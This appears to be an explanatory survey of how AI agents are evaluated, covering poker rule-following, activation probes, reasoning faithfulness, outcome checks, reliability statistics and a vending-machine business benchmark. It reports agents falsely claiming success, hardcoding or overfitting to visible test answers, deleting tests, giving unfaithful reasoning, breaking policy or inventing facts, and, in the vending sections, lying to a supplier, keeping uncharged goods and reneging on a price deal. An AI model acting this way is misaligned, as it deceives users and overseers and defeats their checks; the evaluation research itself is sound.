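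All but one of the 218 misapplications (99.5%) were risk-averse. In these cases the rule required a raise and Haiku called, checked (passed without betting) or folded. Wang argues that a model that couldn't compare two numbers would make mistakes in both directions, but the rule makes cautious errors much more likely. When there is no bet to match, the pot odds are zero, and the rule requires a raise with any hand that has more than 5% equity. Any departure from a required raise is more cautious than the rule. The paper doesn't report how often the rule called for a raise, so it is hard to tell how much of the 99.5% reflects Haiku's caution rather than the rule. Haiku's stated equity was on average 0.19 above the threshold for raising, which is better evidence against an arithmetic problem because a difference that large is hard to miss.

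The rule is also a poor guide to poker. Having more equity than the pot odds is a reason to stay in the hand, but whether to raise depends on how opponents will respond, which the rule ignores. Haiku's call with equity of 0.42 may have been sensible, but it counts as an error because the agent had instructions to apply the rule, restated it and then didn't follow it. A company that gives an agent a refund policy, for example, usually wants the agent to apply it, or at least to say that it is making an exception.

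Wang then gave two of the four seats an extra instruction to apply the rule mechanically, add no caveats about the quality of the hand, and raise whenever the rule required it. Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference policy rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Much of the problem was therefore in how the agent treated the rule, not in an inability to apply it. The study measured agreement with the same crude rule, not winnings, so the higher agreement doesn't show that the agent played better poker.

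Giving the agent the rule without asking it to write out its reasoning didn't reliably help. In the main games, one seat had the rule but had to reply with only an action. With Haiku, this seat matched the reference policy 54.6% of the time, compared with 61.0% for the seat that reasoned step by step without the rule. Because the seats differed in both the rule and the written reasoning, the comparison doesn't show whether the rule was useless or the agent needed to write out its reasoning to apply it.

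DeepSeek-Reasoner made different kinds of errors. In the same diagnostic test, rule misapplications accounted for only 8.4% of its errors and 3.1% of its decisions. Most of its errors came from close calls and poor estimates of equity, which were usually too low. A tool that calculates equity might help such a model a lot, while a firmer instruction to follow the rule would help little. Knowing only that both models often departed from the reference policy would not show that they may need different fixes.

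The study has one author and covers three models, only two of which were given the diagnostic test. Wang describes the test as independent of the reference policy because it compares an agent's decision with the agent's own stated rule. Identifying a contradiction does not require the reference policy, but Wang classified only the decisions that were errors under that policy. Requiring four labelled lines may also have changed how the agents decided.

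### Information inside the model

The numbers an agent writes may not reflect everything the model has worked out. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for information about opponents inside three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In their simplest game, the model and an opponent each choose action A or B, and the two choices together determine how many points each player receives. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability that the model doesn't know. The prompt lists the payoffs and up to 30 earlier rounds, and the model must reply with one letter.

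Just before the model answered, the researchers recorded its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They then trained a linear probe to estimate the opponent's strategy from them. The probe has the form

$$\hat{b} = \text{softmax}(Wh + c)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $W$ and $c$ are values that the researchers fitted using games with known answers, and the softmax function turns the result into probabilities. They call the estimate $\hat{b}$ an internal belief, by which they mean the most accurate information that such a simple formula can recover when the model chooses. Separately, they gave the model the same history and asked it to state the opponent's strategy in words.

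They repeated this comparison for other hidden facts, including an opponent's card in a small poker game and a player's secret identity in a word game. The probes were more accurate than the models' own statements in four of five cases. The exception was a secret word, for which the researchers had to use a weaker method of reading the activations. The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they learned from thousands of games with the answers supplied, while the models had to answer without practice.

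Sobotka and colleagues also calculated what the models would have earned by acting on these beliefs. Suppose move A earns 8 points if the opponent plays A and 1 if the opponent plays B, while move B earns 3 and 6. If the opponent plays A 70% of the time, A earns 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9 points on average and B earns 3.9, so a player who believes this should always choose A. If a model chooses A only 60% of the time, it earns 5.1 on average.

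Acting on the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. This figure measures only how often the model could have earned more. The researchers compared a player who always makes the better choice with the probabilities the model gave to both letters, so even a model that chose correctly 99% of the time would count as having something to gain. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama 3.1 70B covered only 34.4% of the distance between random and perfect play, and acting on the decoded belief would have captured 96.2% of the remaining improvement. The conclusion was the same when the researchers counted only each model's most likely letter.

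It's less clear that the models held accurate beliefs about their opponents and ignored them. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, and in about half of such games, including the example prompt in the paper, one action has the higher payoff whatever the opponent does. Any belief about the opponent then leads to the same choice, so a model that chooses wrongly has failed to compare the payoffs. Llama also favoured the letter A, even after the researchers swapped the labels. It often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the better choice, but gave B a much lower probability when B was better. The payoff result is therefore strong evidence that the models chose badly when they had to answer with a single letter, but weaker evidence that they failed to use accurate beliefs about the opponent.

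Newer models did better. GPT-5.4 mini would have gained by acting on its own stated beliefs in only 8.5% of the two-action games. The share rose to 28.1% with a third action, so the improvement didn't fully carry over to slightly harder games. The reasoning models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could work through the problem in writing first, mostly lost the preference for a particular letter.

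### What a probe can and cannot show

When a probe succeeds in reading an answer from a model's activations, the model may not have worked that answer out, because the probe may have learned to calculate it from other information in the activations. To check for this, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the payoffs and history in the prompt. It did no better than chance at finding the game's equilibrium, so the model must have done some of that work. But it came close to the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, which takes little more than counting past moves. The researchers used the probe's estimate of that strategy to calculate lost payoffs, though they found the same pattern when they used the models' own stated beliefs.

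Researchers can test whether the information also affects what the model does by changing the activations, a method known as steering. When Sobotka and colleagues steered the activations toward a different belief about the opponent, the models' choices moved in the expected direction in around 70% of trials. Chance would give 50%, so the decoded belief had some influence on the choice, but not much.

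Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found a similar gap between what a model says and does in a game without an opponent. They had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid with walls, collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The model could see the whole grid, and a program could calculate the shortest route from every square. In three cases the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. The researchers selected these from a set of failures, so the cases don't show how often this happens.

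The main measurement in the study combines the probe's estimate of where the agent is with an estimate of how much the agent values each position. The belief-action gap is

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat{q}}[g(T(s,a'))] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat{q}}[g(T(s,a))]$$

where $\hat{q}$ gives the probability of each possible state $s$, $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows from action $a$, and $g$ is the value placed on it. In words, it is the difference in expected value between the best available move and the one the agent made. Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to move at once to 0.268 after it had reasoned.

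The fall from 0.467 to 0.268 suggests that reasoning makes the model's actions more consistent with its knowledge, but the measurement depends on a weak estimate. The researchers inferred the values from the model's own moves, and the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, with four directions to choose from. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so the two scores may not be on quite the same scale.

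In this study, probes were no more accurate than asking the model. On the 15 positions where the researchers compared the two, the model always reported correctly whether a neighbouring square was blocked, while the probes were right between 73% and 100% of the time, depending on the direction. Sobotka and colleagues found that probes did better than asking, probably because the questions were different. The model can look up a wall in the prompt, but it has to estimate an opponent's strategy from a history of moves.

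Okcu and colleagues also found that reading information from a model's activations can be easier than using them to control its choices. At a point where a readout predicted well how settled the model's choice was, steering the activations toward a chosen action succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as pushing them in a random direction. Changing the written reasoning had far more effect. Adding a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct switched its preferred action in 62.5% to 100% of cases, depending on how confident it had been, compared with 9.6% for a neutral sentence.

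### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

If editing an agent's reasoning changes its action, the reasoning must have some influence on the action, but it may still leave out the factor that mattered most. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Wang's test can't establish faithfulness, because it compares one part of the text with another. An agent could decide to call first, then write numbers and a rule that support calling, and pass the test every time.

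Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models can give misleading reasons for their answers. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) recounts that changes such as reordering the options in a multiple-choice question could alter the models' answers. Their written explanations argued plausibly for the new answer without mentioning the change that caused it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, tested the reasoning directly by cutting it short, inserting mistakes, paraphrasing it or replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is cut or replaced with filler, the model didn't need the reasoning to reach it.

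Later studies applied Turpin and colleagues' approach to reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering. Chen and colleagues (2025) inserted hints that pointed to an answer and checked whether models that used a hint acknowledged it. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints it used only 39% of the time. Reasoning models still seem to disclose such influences more often than other models do. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison that found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than models without this training, but the comparison used only hints that appealed to a user's opinion.

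Young's own study shows how much such percentages depend on how researchers score the reasoning, as Wang's did for poker decisions. It collected 10,276 cases in which 12 open models changed their answer to match a misleading hint, and used three methods to decide whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. A search for set phrases found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases. Adding a panel of LLM judges for the cases in which the search found none raised this to 82.6%. The third method asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning presented the hint as a reason for the answer, and put the figure at 69.7%.

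The methods' results differed most for hints that came from a user's stated opinion. The search with the panel counted 97.3% of these cases as faithful and Claude counted 53.9%, mainly because a model can mention that a professor favours an answer without saying that it chose the answer for that reason. The choice of method also changed which models looked most honest. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 with the panel and seventh with Claude. Mentioning a hint is different from admitting to relying on it, so none of these methods is simply wrong, but readers can't tell from a single percentage which of the two the researchers measured.

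*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem, and that a model can keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. Okcu and colleagues saw the second effect in the grid. They interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction. Its choice typically stopped changing about halfway through. In the 753 decisions where they could find a sentence announcing the move, the choice had almost always settled before that sentence, typically about 520 tokens earlier (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time).

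According to Wang, Haiku called because cautious language, such as "marginal strength", overrode the rule. But in the logged hand, Haiku wrote that phrase after announcing its decision, so writing it can't have caused the decision. Haiku may have leaned toward a call from the start and justified it afterwards. The instruction to apply the rule mechanically doesn't show which explanation is right, because it both prohibited caveats and told the agent that it must raise. Interrupting Haiku after each labelled line and asking for a move would show when it settled on the call.

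### Do the poker and bandit results conflict?

In the bandit experiment, Gemma 2 27B usually worked out which button was best and then pressed another. In poker, agents carried out their announced decisions at least 98% of the time. These results don't conflict, because the studies measured different things. The bandit study compared the model's calculations with the button it pressed and didn't separately record what it had decided, so the mismatch could have arisen either when the model made its decision or when it acted on it. The poker figure covers only whether agents acted on the decisions they announced.

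The poker agents also have a gap when it is measured the way the bandit study measured it. Haiku's decision did not follow from its own numbers and rule 11.3% of the time, and it then carried out that decision almost every time. The poker study therefore locates the gap more exactly, between the reasoning and the decision. The bandit answer printed by Schmied and colleagues fits this, since the model announced the wrong button before pressing it. One answer can't show that the rest followed the same pattern, but the researchers could check by counting how often the model pressed the last button it announced.

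The sizes of the two gaps can't be compared, because the bandit task required the model to try something unfamiliar and the study counted failures only among cases where the calculations were correct. The poker study also doesn't show that failures always occur at this point, since DeepSeek-Reasoner rarely misapplied the rule and more often started from a bad estimate. The models in Sobotka and colleagues' games wrote no reasoning, so their actions couldn't be compared with a stated decision.

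In a simple setting like this one, an agent's announced decision is a good predictor of its next action but a poor guide to whether that action is right. Haiku almost never contradicted its announced decision, yet it departed from the reference policy in 38% of diagnostic test decisions. A monitor that checked only whether the agent did what it announced would have approved nearly all of them.

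## Scoring an agent by the state it leaves behind

A program can calculate a good move in poker, but most work has no calculable best move. A support agent, for example, can handle a hotel guest's request in several sensible ways that no formula ranks. Testers can usually still describe what the finished job should look like, so they let the agent work however it chooses and then run an outcome check on the end state.

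Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a guest who asks a travel support agent for a quiet room, away from the elevators and ice machines. The agent replies that it has added the request, but the booking's special-requests field is still empty.

### Building the check

ThinkingBox is software for catching such false successes. Microsoft released it with 507 business tasks set in five fictional organisations, including a travel company, an auto insurer and an online bank. A test of the quiet-room task works as follows:

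1. The tester writes the starting records, which are a booking with no special requests and an open support ticket.
2. The tester writes the required end state, in which the booking contains the request and the ticket is solved with the correct resolution.
3. For each run, the software starts new copies of the tools and loads the starting records.
4. The agent can change the records only through those tools. Another language model plays the guest and gives the booking reference and the preference only when the agent asks for them.
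5. When the conversation ends, the software collects the records through functions that the agent never sees, and a program compares them with the required end state.

The fresh start in step 3 is essential because, if records carried over between runs, an agent that did nothing could pass when an earlier agent had already added the request. Hiding the required end state from the agent also matters, since the agent could otherwise copy the answer without working it out.

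To compare the records, the program calculates a hash of each database, a short code that changes if any of the data changes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), the research paper on ThinkingBox, explains that an agent passes only if it makes exactly the required changes and no incorrect additional ones. The quiet-room task also requires the agent to tell the guest that the room is subject to availability, which leaves no trace in the database. The agent can say this in many ways, so an LLM judge reads the reply and answers a single yes-or-no question, whether the agent told the guest.

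### Why the right tool calls are not enough

A tester could instead compare the agent's tool calls with a list of expected calls, such as looking up the booking, looking up the guest, changing the booking and closing the ticket. This comparison would fail an agent that opened the ticket first or skipped an unnecessary lookup, even if the guest got the room. It could also pass an agent whose calls failed or changed the wrong booking.

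Microsoft sorted the failed runs of 12 models by their main cause. On average, 77.5% failed because the agent didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search. In another 12.1%, the call worked but made the wrong change. In 2.5%, the agent never attempted the required change, and the remaining 7.9% failed because of what it told the user. Most failing agents therefore attempted the work, and a tester who saw only their calls, not the results, could easily mistake some of these runs for successes.

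### Three ways to define the right result

Barres and colleagues' τ²-bench uses two kinds of check. The airline and retail tasks compare the final database with a goal state, much as ThinkingBox does. In the telecom tasks, the agent helps a customer repair a phone connection. Barres and colleagues built these tasks from small parts. Each part has one function that creates a problem, such as turning on airplane mode, one that solves it, and one that tests whether the phone has service again. A program combined parts from 15 groups into 2,285 tasks, and the standard test uses 114 of them.

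The program also checks the tests themselves. It applies the solution to each task and confirms that the final tests fail until every step is complete, then pass. This catches tests that a half-finished repair would pass.

AppWorld gives agents 750 tasks in nine simulated apps for things like email, payments and shopping. It scores them with unit tests, small programs that each check one fact about the result. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) point out in *ShellBench* that these tests also fail an agent that makes changes the user didn't request. For example, an agent would fail if it paid the right friend but also emptied the user's shopping cart. AppWorld agents can record whether they succeeded, but the tests don't use this record. It would be an unreliable measure because agents often record success on tasks they have failed, as Advani (2026) shows in *From Confident Closing to Silent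 Failure*.

SWE-bench applies the same idea to software. The agent receives a real project's code and a description of a bug or missing feature, then edits the code. The tester runs tests of the new behaviour and older tests that show whether the agent broke anything. The end state is the edited code, but the tests check what it does, so two very different edits can both pass.

A full database match catches every unwanted change, but it also rejects good solutions that the task's author didn't think of. Tests of particular facts allow for other solutions but miss any damage they don't check for. AppWorld's combination of the two addresses both problems, but the author has to do more work to decide in advance which changes are acceptable.

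### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A single pass shows that an agent can do a task, but it may fail the same task next time, because language models choose their words partly at random. Suppose an agent has probability $p$ of completing a task and its attempts are independent. The chance that it succeeds in all of $k$ attempts, which Yao and colleagues named pass^k when they introduced τ-bench, is

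$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

An agent that gets a refund right 90% of the time has a $0.9^8$, or 43%, chance of getting eight in a row right. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, or $1-(1-p)^k$. It suits problems such as writing code, where a tester can try several attempts and keep one that works. Customer service rarely allows this, because a mistake such as canceling the wrong flight affects the customer immediately.

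Testers don't know $p$, so they run the task $n$ times, count the successes $c$, and estimate pass^k as

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The numerator counts the ways to choose $k$ runs that all succeeded, and the denominator counts the ways to choose any $k$ runs. With 9 successes in 10 runs and $k = 8$, the estimate is 9/45, or 0.2. The estimate is right on average, though it can be far off in a single test. An agent whose true success rate is 90% will pass all ten runs about 35% of the time, which gives an estimate of 1. Over many such tests, the estimates average 0.43, which is the agent's true chance of succeeding in eight runs out of eight ($0.9^8$).

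*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) proves that raising the observed success rate to the power $k$ overestimates pass^k on average. In the same example, this shortcut would average 0.55, while the true value is 0.43. However, the correct formula gives zero whenever an agent has fewer than $k$ successes, so *One Success Isn't Reliability* uses the shortcut in its graph of consistency. If an agent passes a task 19 times out of 20, the correct formula estimates its chance of 20 straight successes as zero, while the shortcut gives 36%.

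Testers also have to estimate pass^k for each task before averaging, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes. For example, an agent that always succeeds at one task and always fails at another has a pass^3 of 50%, but cubing its average success rate of 50% would give 12.5%. An agent that averages 90% over many tasks could have a pass^8 anywhere between 43% and 90%, depending on how its failures are spread across the tasks.

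### How consistent current agents are

ThinkingBox and ShellBench both repeat every task. For ThinkingBox, Microsoft ran each of 12 models 20 times on each task. ShellBench's 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records, are based on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. Koc and colleagues tested 19 models on them in up to five harnesses and at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task for every combination, for 84,600 attempts in all.

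| Test and model | Attempts per task | Single attempt | At least one success | Every attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkingBox, GPT-5.4 | 20 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| ThinkingBox, Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 37.9% | 70.0% | 13.8% |
| ThinkingBox, Kimi-K2.6 | 20 | 37.7% | 84.2% | 3.2% |
| ShellBench, all models | 3 | 42.9% | 59.9% | 26.5% |
| ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |

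GPT-5.4 had the best single-attempt score of the models in Microsoft's test, yet it passed all 20 attempts on only 128 of the 507 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 had almost the same single-attempt score, but Kimi solved more tasks at least once, while Opus was much more likely to solve a task again after solving it once. Kimi would suit a company that can check each result and discard the failures, and Opus would suit one that can't. Stronger successors to these models have since been released, so this difference between breadth and consistency matters more than the scores themselves.

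In ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra succeeded three times in a row in 48.8% of cases, about twice the 24% predicted by cubing its single-attempt rate. The rates differed because some combinations of task and settings were reliably easy for it and others reliably hard. The choice of model usually affected the result far more than the choice of harness. The typical difference between the best and worst model in the same harness was 47.9 percentage points, compared with 8.3 points between harnesses for the same model. Among the five best models, though, the differences were similar, at 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between harnesses.

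Running the same task again doesn't test whether an agent can handle a slightly different one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency across both repeats and variations, using 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in 136 families of four, which vary details like names and layout but require the same skill. Each model answered every question six times. These are single questions without tools, so the results don't directly measure agents' actions, but they show how quickly small error rates add up.

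GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent of 18 models, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try. Its estimated chance of answering the same question correctly four times in a row was 97.5%, but its chance of answering all four related questions in a family correctly, four times each, was 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2%, 87.8% and 63.0% on the same three measures. For both models, most of the drop came from adding related questions rather than from repeating the same one.

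Only about half of the shortfall in the strictest score came from inconsistency. The rest came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong, so these failure rates would overstate how often models fail easy questions in general. Four people each answered the first question in every family once, and 90.8% of their answers were correct, but nobody tested whether they would be right every time.

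More reasoning can make a model more consistent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% on the strictest measure at low effort and 67.6% at its highest setting. But the extra reasoning makes every answer slower and more expensive, and it helped much less with pictures than with text. Measuring consistency is also expensive. Testing Microsoft's 12 models took 121,680 runs.

### Checks that approve bad work

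An outcome check can miss whatever its author didn't think to test. For example, if the right response to a refund request is to refuse it, the database should stay the same, so an agent that does nothing passes a database match. Similarly, the simulated customer in τ-bench sometimes approved an action and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could carry it out, and some of these runs passed by accident.

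A tester can find many such holes by running the check on an agent that does nothing and on deliberately incomplete work. This is easy for Barres and colleagues' telecom tasks, because a program can leave out one step of the solution at a time. It takes more effort for a task like writing a report, where someone has to think up and write plausible bad versions.

Agents can also pass by interfering with the check. A coding agent can delete a failing test if it can edit the folder that holds the tests, or copy the expected answer if that is stored somewhere on the machine. Evaluators can prevent this by keeping the agent and the check apart, as ThinkingBox does with its hidden functions. This requires building and maintaining extra software, which can itself contain mistakes.

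Even a well-isolated check can mislead if the agent can see some of the examples it will be scored on. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, tested this by asking coding agents to build other agents for jobs such as translating scientific PDFs or repairing software. When building from scratch or extending an existing program, the coding agent received a written specification and two example cases it could use to test its work along the way. The researchers then froze the finished program, confirmed that nothing had changed, and ran it on six held-out cases whose inputs and scoring rules had never been in the coding agent's workspace.

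Five models each built ten agents from scratch. Eleven of these 50 agents scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases, but those 11 averaged only 9.9 on the held-out cases, slightly below the average of 11.2 for all 50. A high visible score therefore did not indicate that an agent would do better on new cases. One coding agent had written the answers to its two examples into the program.

The held-out cases deliberately covered parts of the specification that the examples left out, so an honest but incomplete program would also do badly on them. The fall from 90 to 9.9 therefore doesn't measure cheating, or even overfitting, which means tailoring a solution to the examples at the expense of other cases. The study's optimisation tasks are a cleaner test of overfitting, because the visible and held-out cases came from the same pool. On these tasks, the coding agents improved existing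 programs by an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the held-out ones. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote instructions triggered by keywords from the visible tasks, which raised the score by 59.4 points on those tasks and lowered it by 15.1 on the held-out ones.

Showing the coding agent more examples didn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues tried zero, one, two and four examples on two of the tasks, with three attempts each. On both tasks, the average held-out score was about 30 points higher with two examples than with none. With four examples instead of two, the average didn't change on PDF translation and fell from 33.5 to 15.2 on a slide-making task, though three attempts are too few to show that the extra examples caused the drop.

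An LLM judge reviewed the source code of all 50 agents, but its scores barely distinguished the ones that worked from the ones that didn't. Excluding the weakest model, it gave an average of 44.2 to agents that scored zero on the held-out cases and 45.8 to the others. In a different part of the study, one program ran without errors and reported that its work was complete, but left four of its five required kinds of output empty in every held-out case. It had passed basic checks that it started, finished on time and produced a readable file.

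Held-out tests are therefore worth having, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes, and they stop being held out once their answers spread. Kelly and colleagues compromised by publishing about a fifth of their questions and keeping the other 432 private. ShellBench similarly marked 20 of its 100 tasks for release.

### Right result, wrong procedure

An agent can reach the right end state while breaking the rules. In the airline case, it could do this by cancelling without the customer's confirmation. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this corrupt success in *Beyond Task Completion*. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. An LLM judge then read the transcripts and checked whether the agent followed the policy, described it correctly, took the actions it claimed to have taken, reported data accurately, respected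 the customer's wishes and answered every question.

Between 27% and 78% of the runs that passed the outcome check failed at least one of these tests. Once the researchers excluded those runs, GPT-5's success rate on the retail tasks fell from 79% to 58% and Kimi's fell from 61% to 27%. Mistral's fell from 68% to 16%, which moved it from above Kimi to below it. GPT-5 was the most consistent of the three in retail, but its chance of passing four times in a row fell from 58% to 24%.

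In the airline tasks, only 24% to 35% of each model's violations were actions that broke the policy. Most of the others were false or unsupported statements, such as a made-up flight detail or rule. These can harm a customer too, but a small misstatement counts as much towards the score as an unauthorised refund.

The judge was GPT-5, one of the models under test, which could have biased the comparison. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline cases that it had marked as corrupt and agreed with it about 94% to 95% of the time. They didn't check the successes it had approved, so it may have missed some violations. The models are also more than a year old, and a stronger agent may break fewer rules.

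ShellBench suggests that newer agents still have this problem. More than half of its 721 criteria concern safety, such as keeping private information out of an email reply. Of the attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% failed at least one safety criterion. ShellBench's tasks and criteria differ too much from τ-bench's for this figure to show an improvement. The figure is uncertain because, when human reviewers checked a sample of the LLM judge's safety decisions, they agreed with only 10 of the 17 failures, though they agreed with 81 of the 84 passes.

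To catch corrupt success, testers have to score the procedure as well as the end state. They need a written policy to compare the agent's behaviour with and a judge to read every transcript, and the judge's mistakes affect the score. When a rule is clearly defined, such as one requiring the customer's confirmation before a cancellation, a program can often check part of it with less work than a judge by looking at the order of events in the transcript.

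### Checks that reject good work

A stricter check catches more bad work but also rejects more good work. In ShellBench's restaurant task, the agent had to recommend a place that everyone could reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that supported its choice. It picked the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but passed only 220. In 518 attempts, it failed only because it didn't name all the required files. The user had asked for those files, so these were real failures, but the 26% pass rate would mislead someone who only cared about the choice of restaurant.

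Reporting the result for each criterion would avoid this, although it makes models harder to rank. It would also show how much of the score depends on the LLM judge, which graded 90 of ShellBench's 100 tasks. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 89.9% of 278 sampled criteria. A typical task has seven or eight criteria and an attempt has to meet all of them, so one wrong decision by the judge can fail a good attempt. Koc and colleagues didn't compare the judge with people on whole tasks, so the effect on the final scores is unknown.

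SWE-bench shows how hard it is to remove faulty tests. OpenAI found that correct repairs failed some of the benchmark's tests because those tests checked for details that the task description never mentioned. Some descriptions had several reasonable interpretations, only one of which could pass, and some tests passed or failed depending on the operating system. In 2024, OpenAI had three software experts independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified.

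That took more than 5,000 reviews and still left many flaws. OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 problems, choosing ones that its o3 model didn't solve consistently, and found significant flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Problems that a strong model keeps failing are more likely than others to be flawed, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole set. But even if the other 362 problems had no significant flaws, about 16% of SWE-bench Verified would be flawed.

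Faulty tests distort scores more as agents improve. If agents fail most tasks, a few bad tests hardly change the result, but if they pass 80%, bad tests could account for much of the 20% they fail. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the harder set that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that set too. Correcting the tests would not fix every problem with the scores, since project maintainers also reject some code that passes.

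Other benchmarks have needed similar corrections. Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of 251 question families that people had found easy, after an audit revealed unclear questions, wrong answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks where the database match penalised a legitimate solution that another of the benchmark's checks accepted.

Simulated customers also make mistakes, which can cause the agent to fail. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer made errors in 40% of conversations in the retail tasks, and critical errors in 12%. These rates fell to 16% and 6% in the telecom tasks, where the customer could act only through a simulated phone. To get this improvement, they had to build the phone and 30 tools for the customer to use.

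After correcting a check, testers must decide what to do about scores they have already published. Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, gives each task a version number so that its developers can re-grade stored runs instead of paying for new ones. Re-grading works only if the developers kept the evidence that the corrected check needs. Koc and colleagues could reproduce ShellBench's published pass rates from their archived records for 79 of the 94 combinations of model and harness, but reproducing the other 15 would require a final list of accepted runs.

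## Simulated businesses with limited money and stock

ThinkingBox loads fresh records before every run, but in a business, earlier spending limits later choices. An agent that spends $450 of its $500 on drinks can't accept a good offer on snacks the next morning, and if the drinks sell slowly, it may not be able to pay the rent.

Protecting against bad luck also costs money. Suppose a missed sale costs a shop $20, and the shop can fly in a unit for $15 or ship one by sea for $4. A unit flown in saves $20 if the shelf would otherwise have been empty. If not, it replaces a unit the shop would have bought later for $4. Leaving storage costs aside, air freight pays only when the chance of running out is above 11/16, or about 69%. An agent that flies in goods whenever it sees some risk of running out can give a good reason each time and still lose money overall.

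### A year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine. The agent ordered stock by email and told a second agent when to refill the machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well in its best run, but its shortest run lasted only about 18 simulated days. It acted as if its orders had arrived when they hadn't, so its instructions to restock failed. It then looked for a support team that didn't exist, announced that the business had closed, and sent an emergency email protesting fees.

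Andon Labs, the company behind the test, has since replaced it with a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the bank balance after a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

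In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location, where they can undercut one another or trade. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives average balances for three models over six solo runs and four Arena games.

| Model | Alone | Competing with the other two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
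| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

By mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the solo test with $16,484, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000. That figure was calculated rather than earned by a person running the machine, so it is a rough guide to how much room for improvement remains.

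An agent that does best running a business alone may not do best against rivals. TechFeed reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 led the solo test but came second in a three-way competition, with about $7,000 to GPT-5.6 Sol's $7,400. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 in a simulation with the same competitors, where all three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. In poker, agents nearly always carried out the decisions they stated in their own reasoning, but an agent talking to a competitor has a reason to announce something it won't do.

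### What a bank balance leaves out

Claude Fable 5.2 finished the solo test in 12th place with $9,628, although it was one of the strongest models available. 新智元 gives several possible reasons. Fable suspected it was in a test and recalled details of the original paper. It placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly, paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods, and had trouble keeping track of earlier events. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to Fable's reluctance to take risks. The balance reflects all of these factors together, so it can't show how much each one cost.

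Higher balances can also come from bad conduct. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it was already paying $1.00 for sodas that cost it $1.35, and the new supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. A lower balance could therefore mean that a model has worse business sense or that it behaved better.

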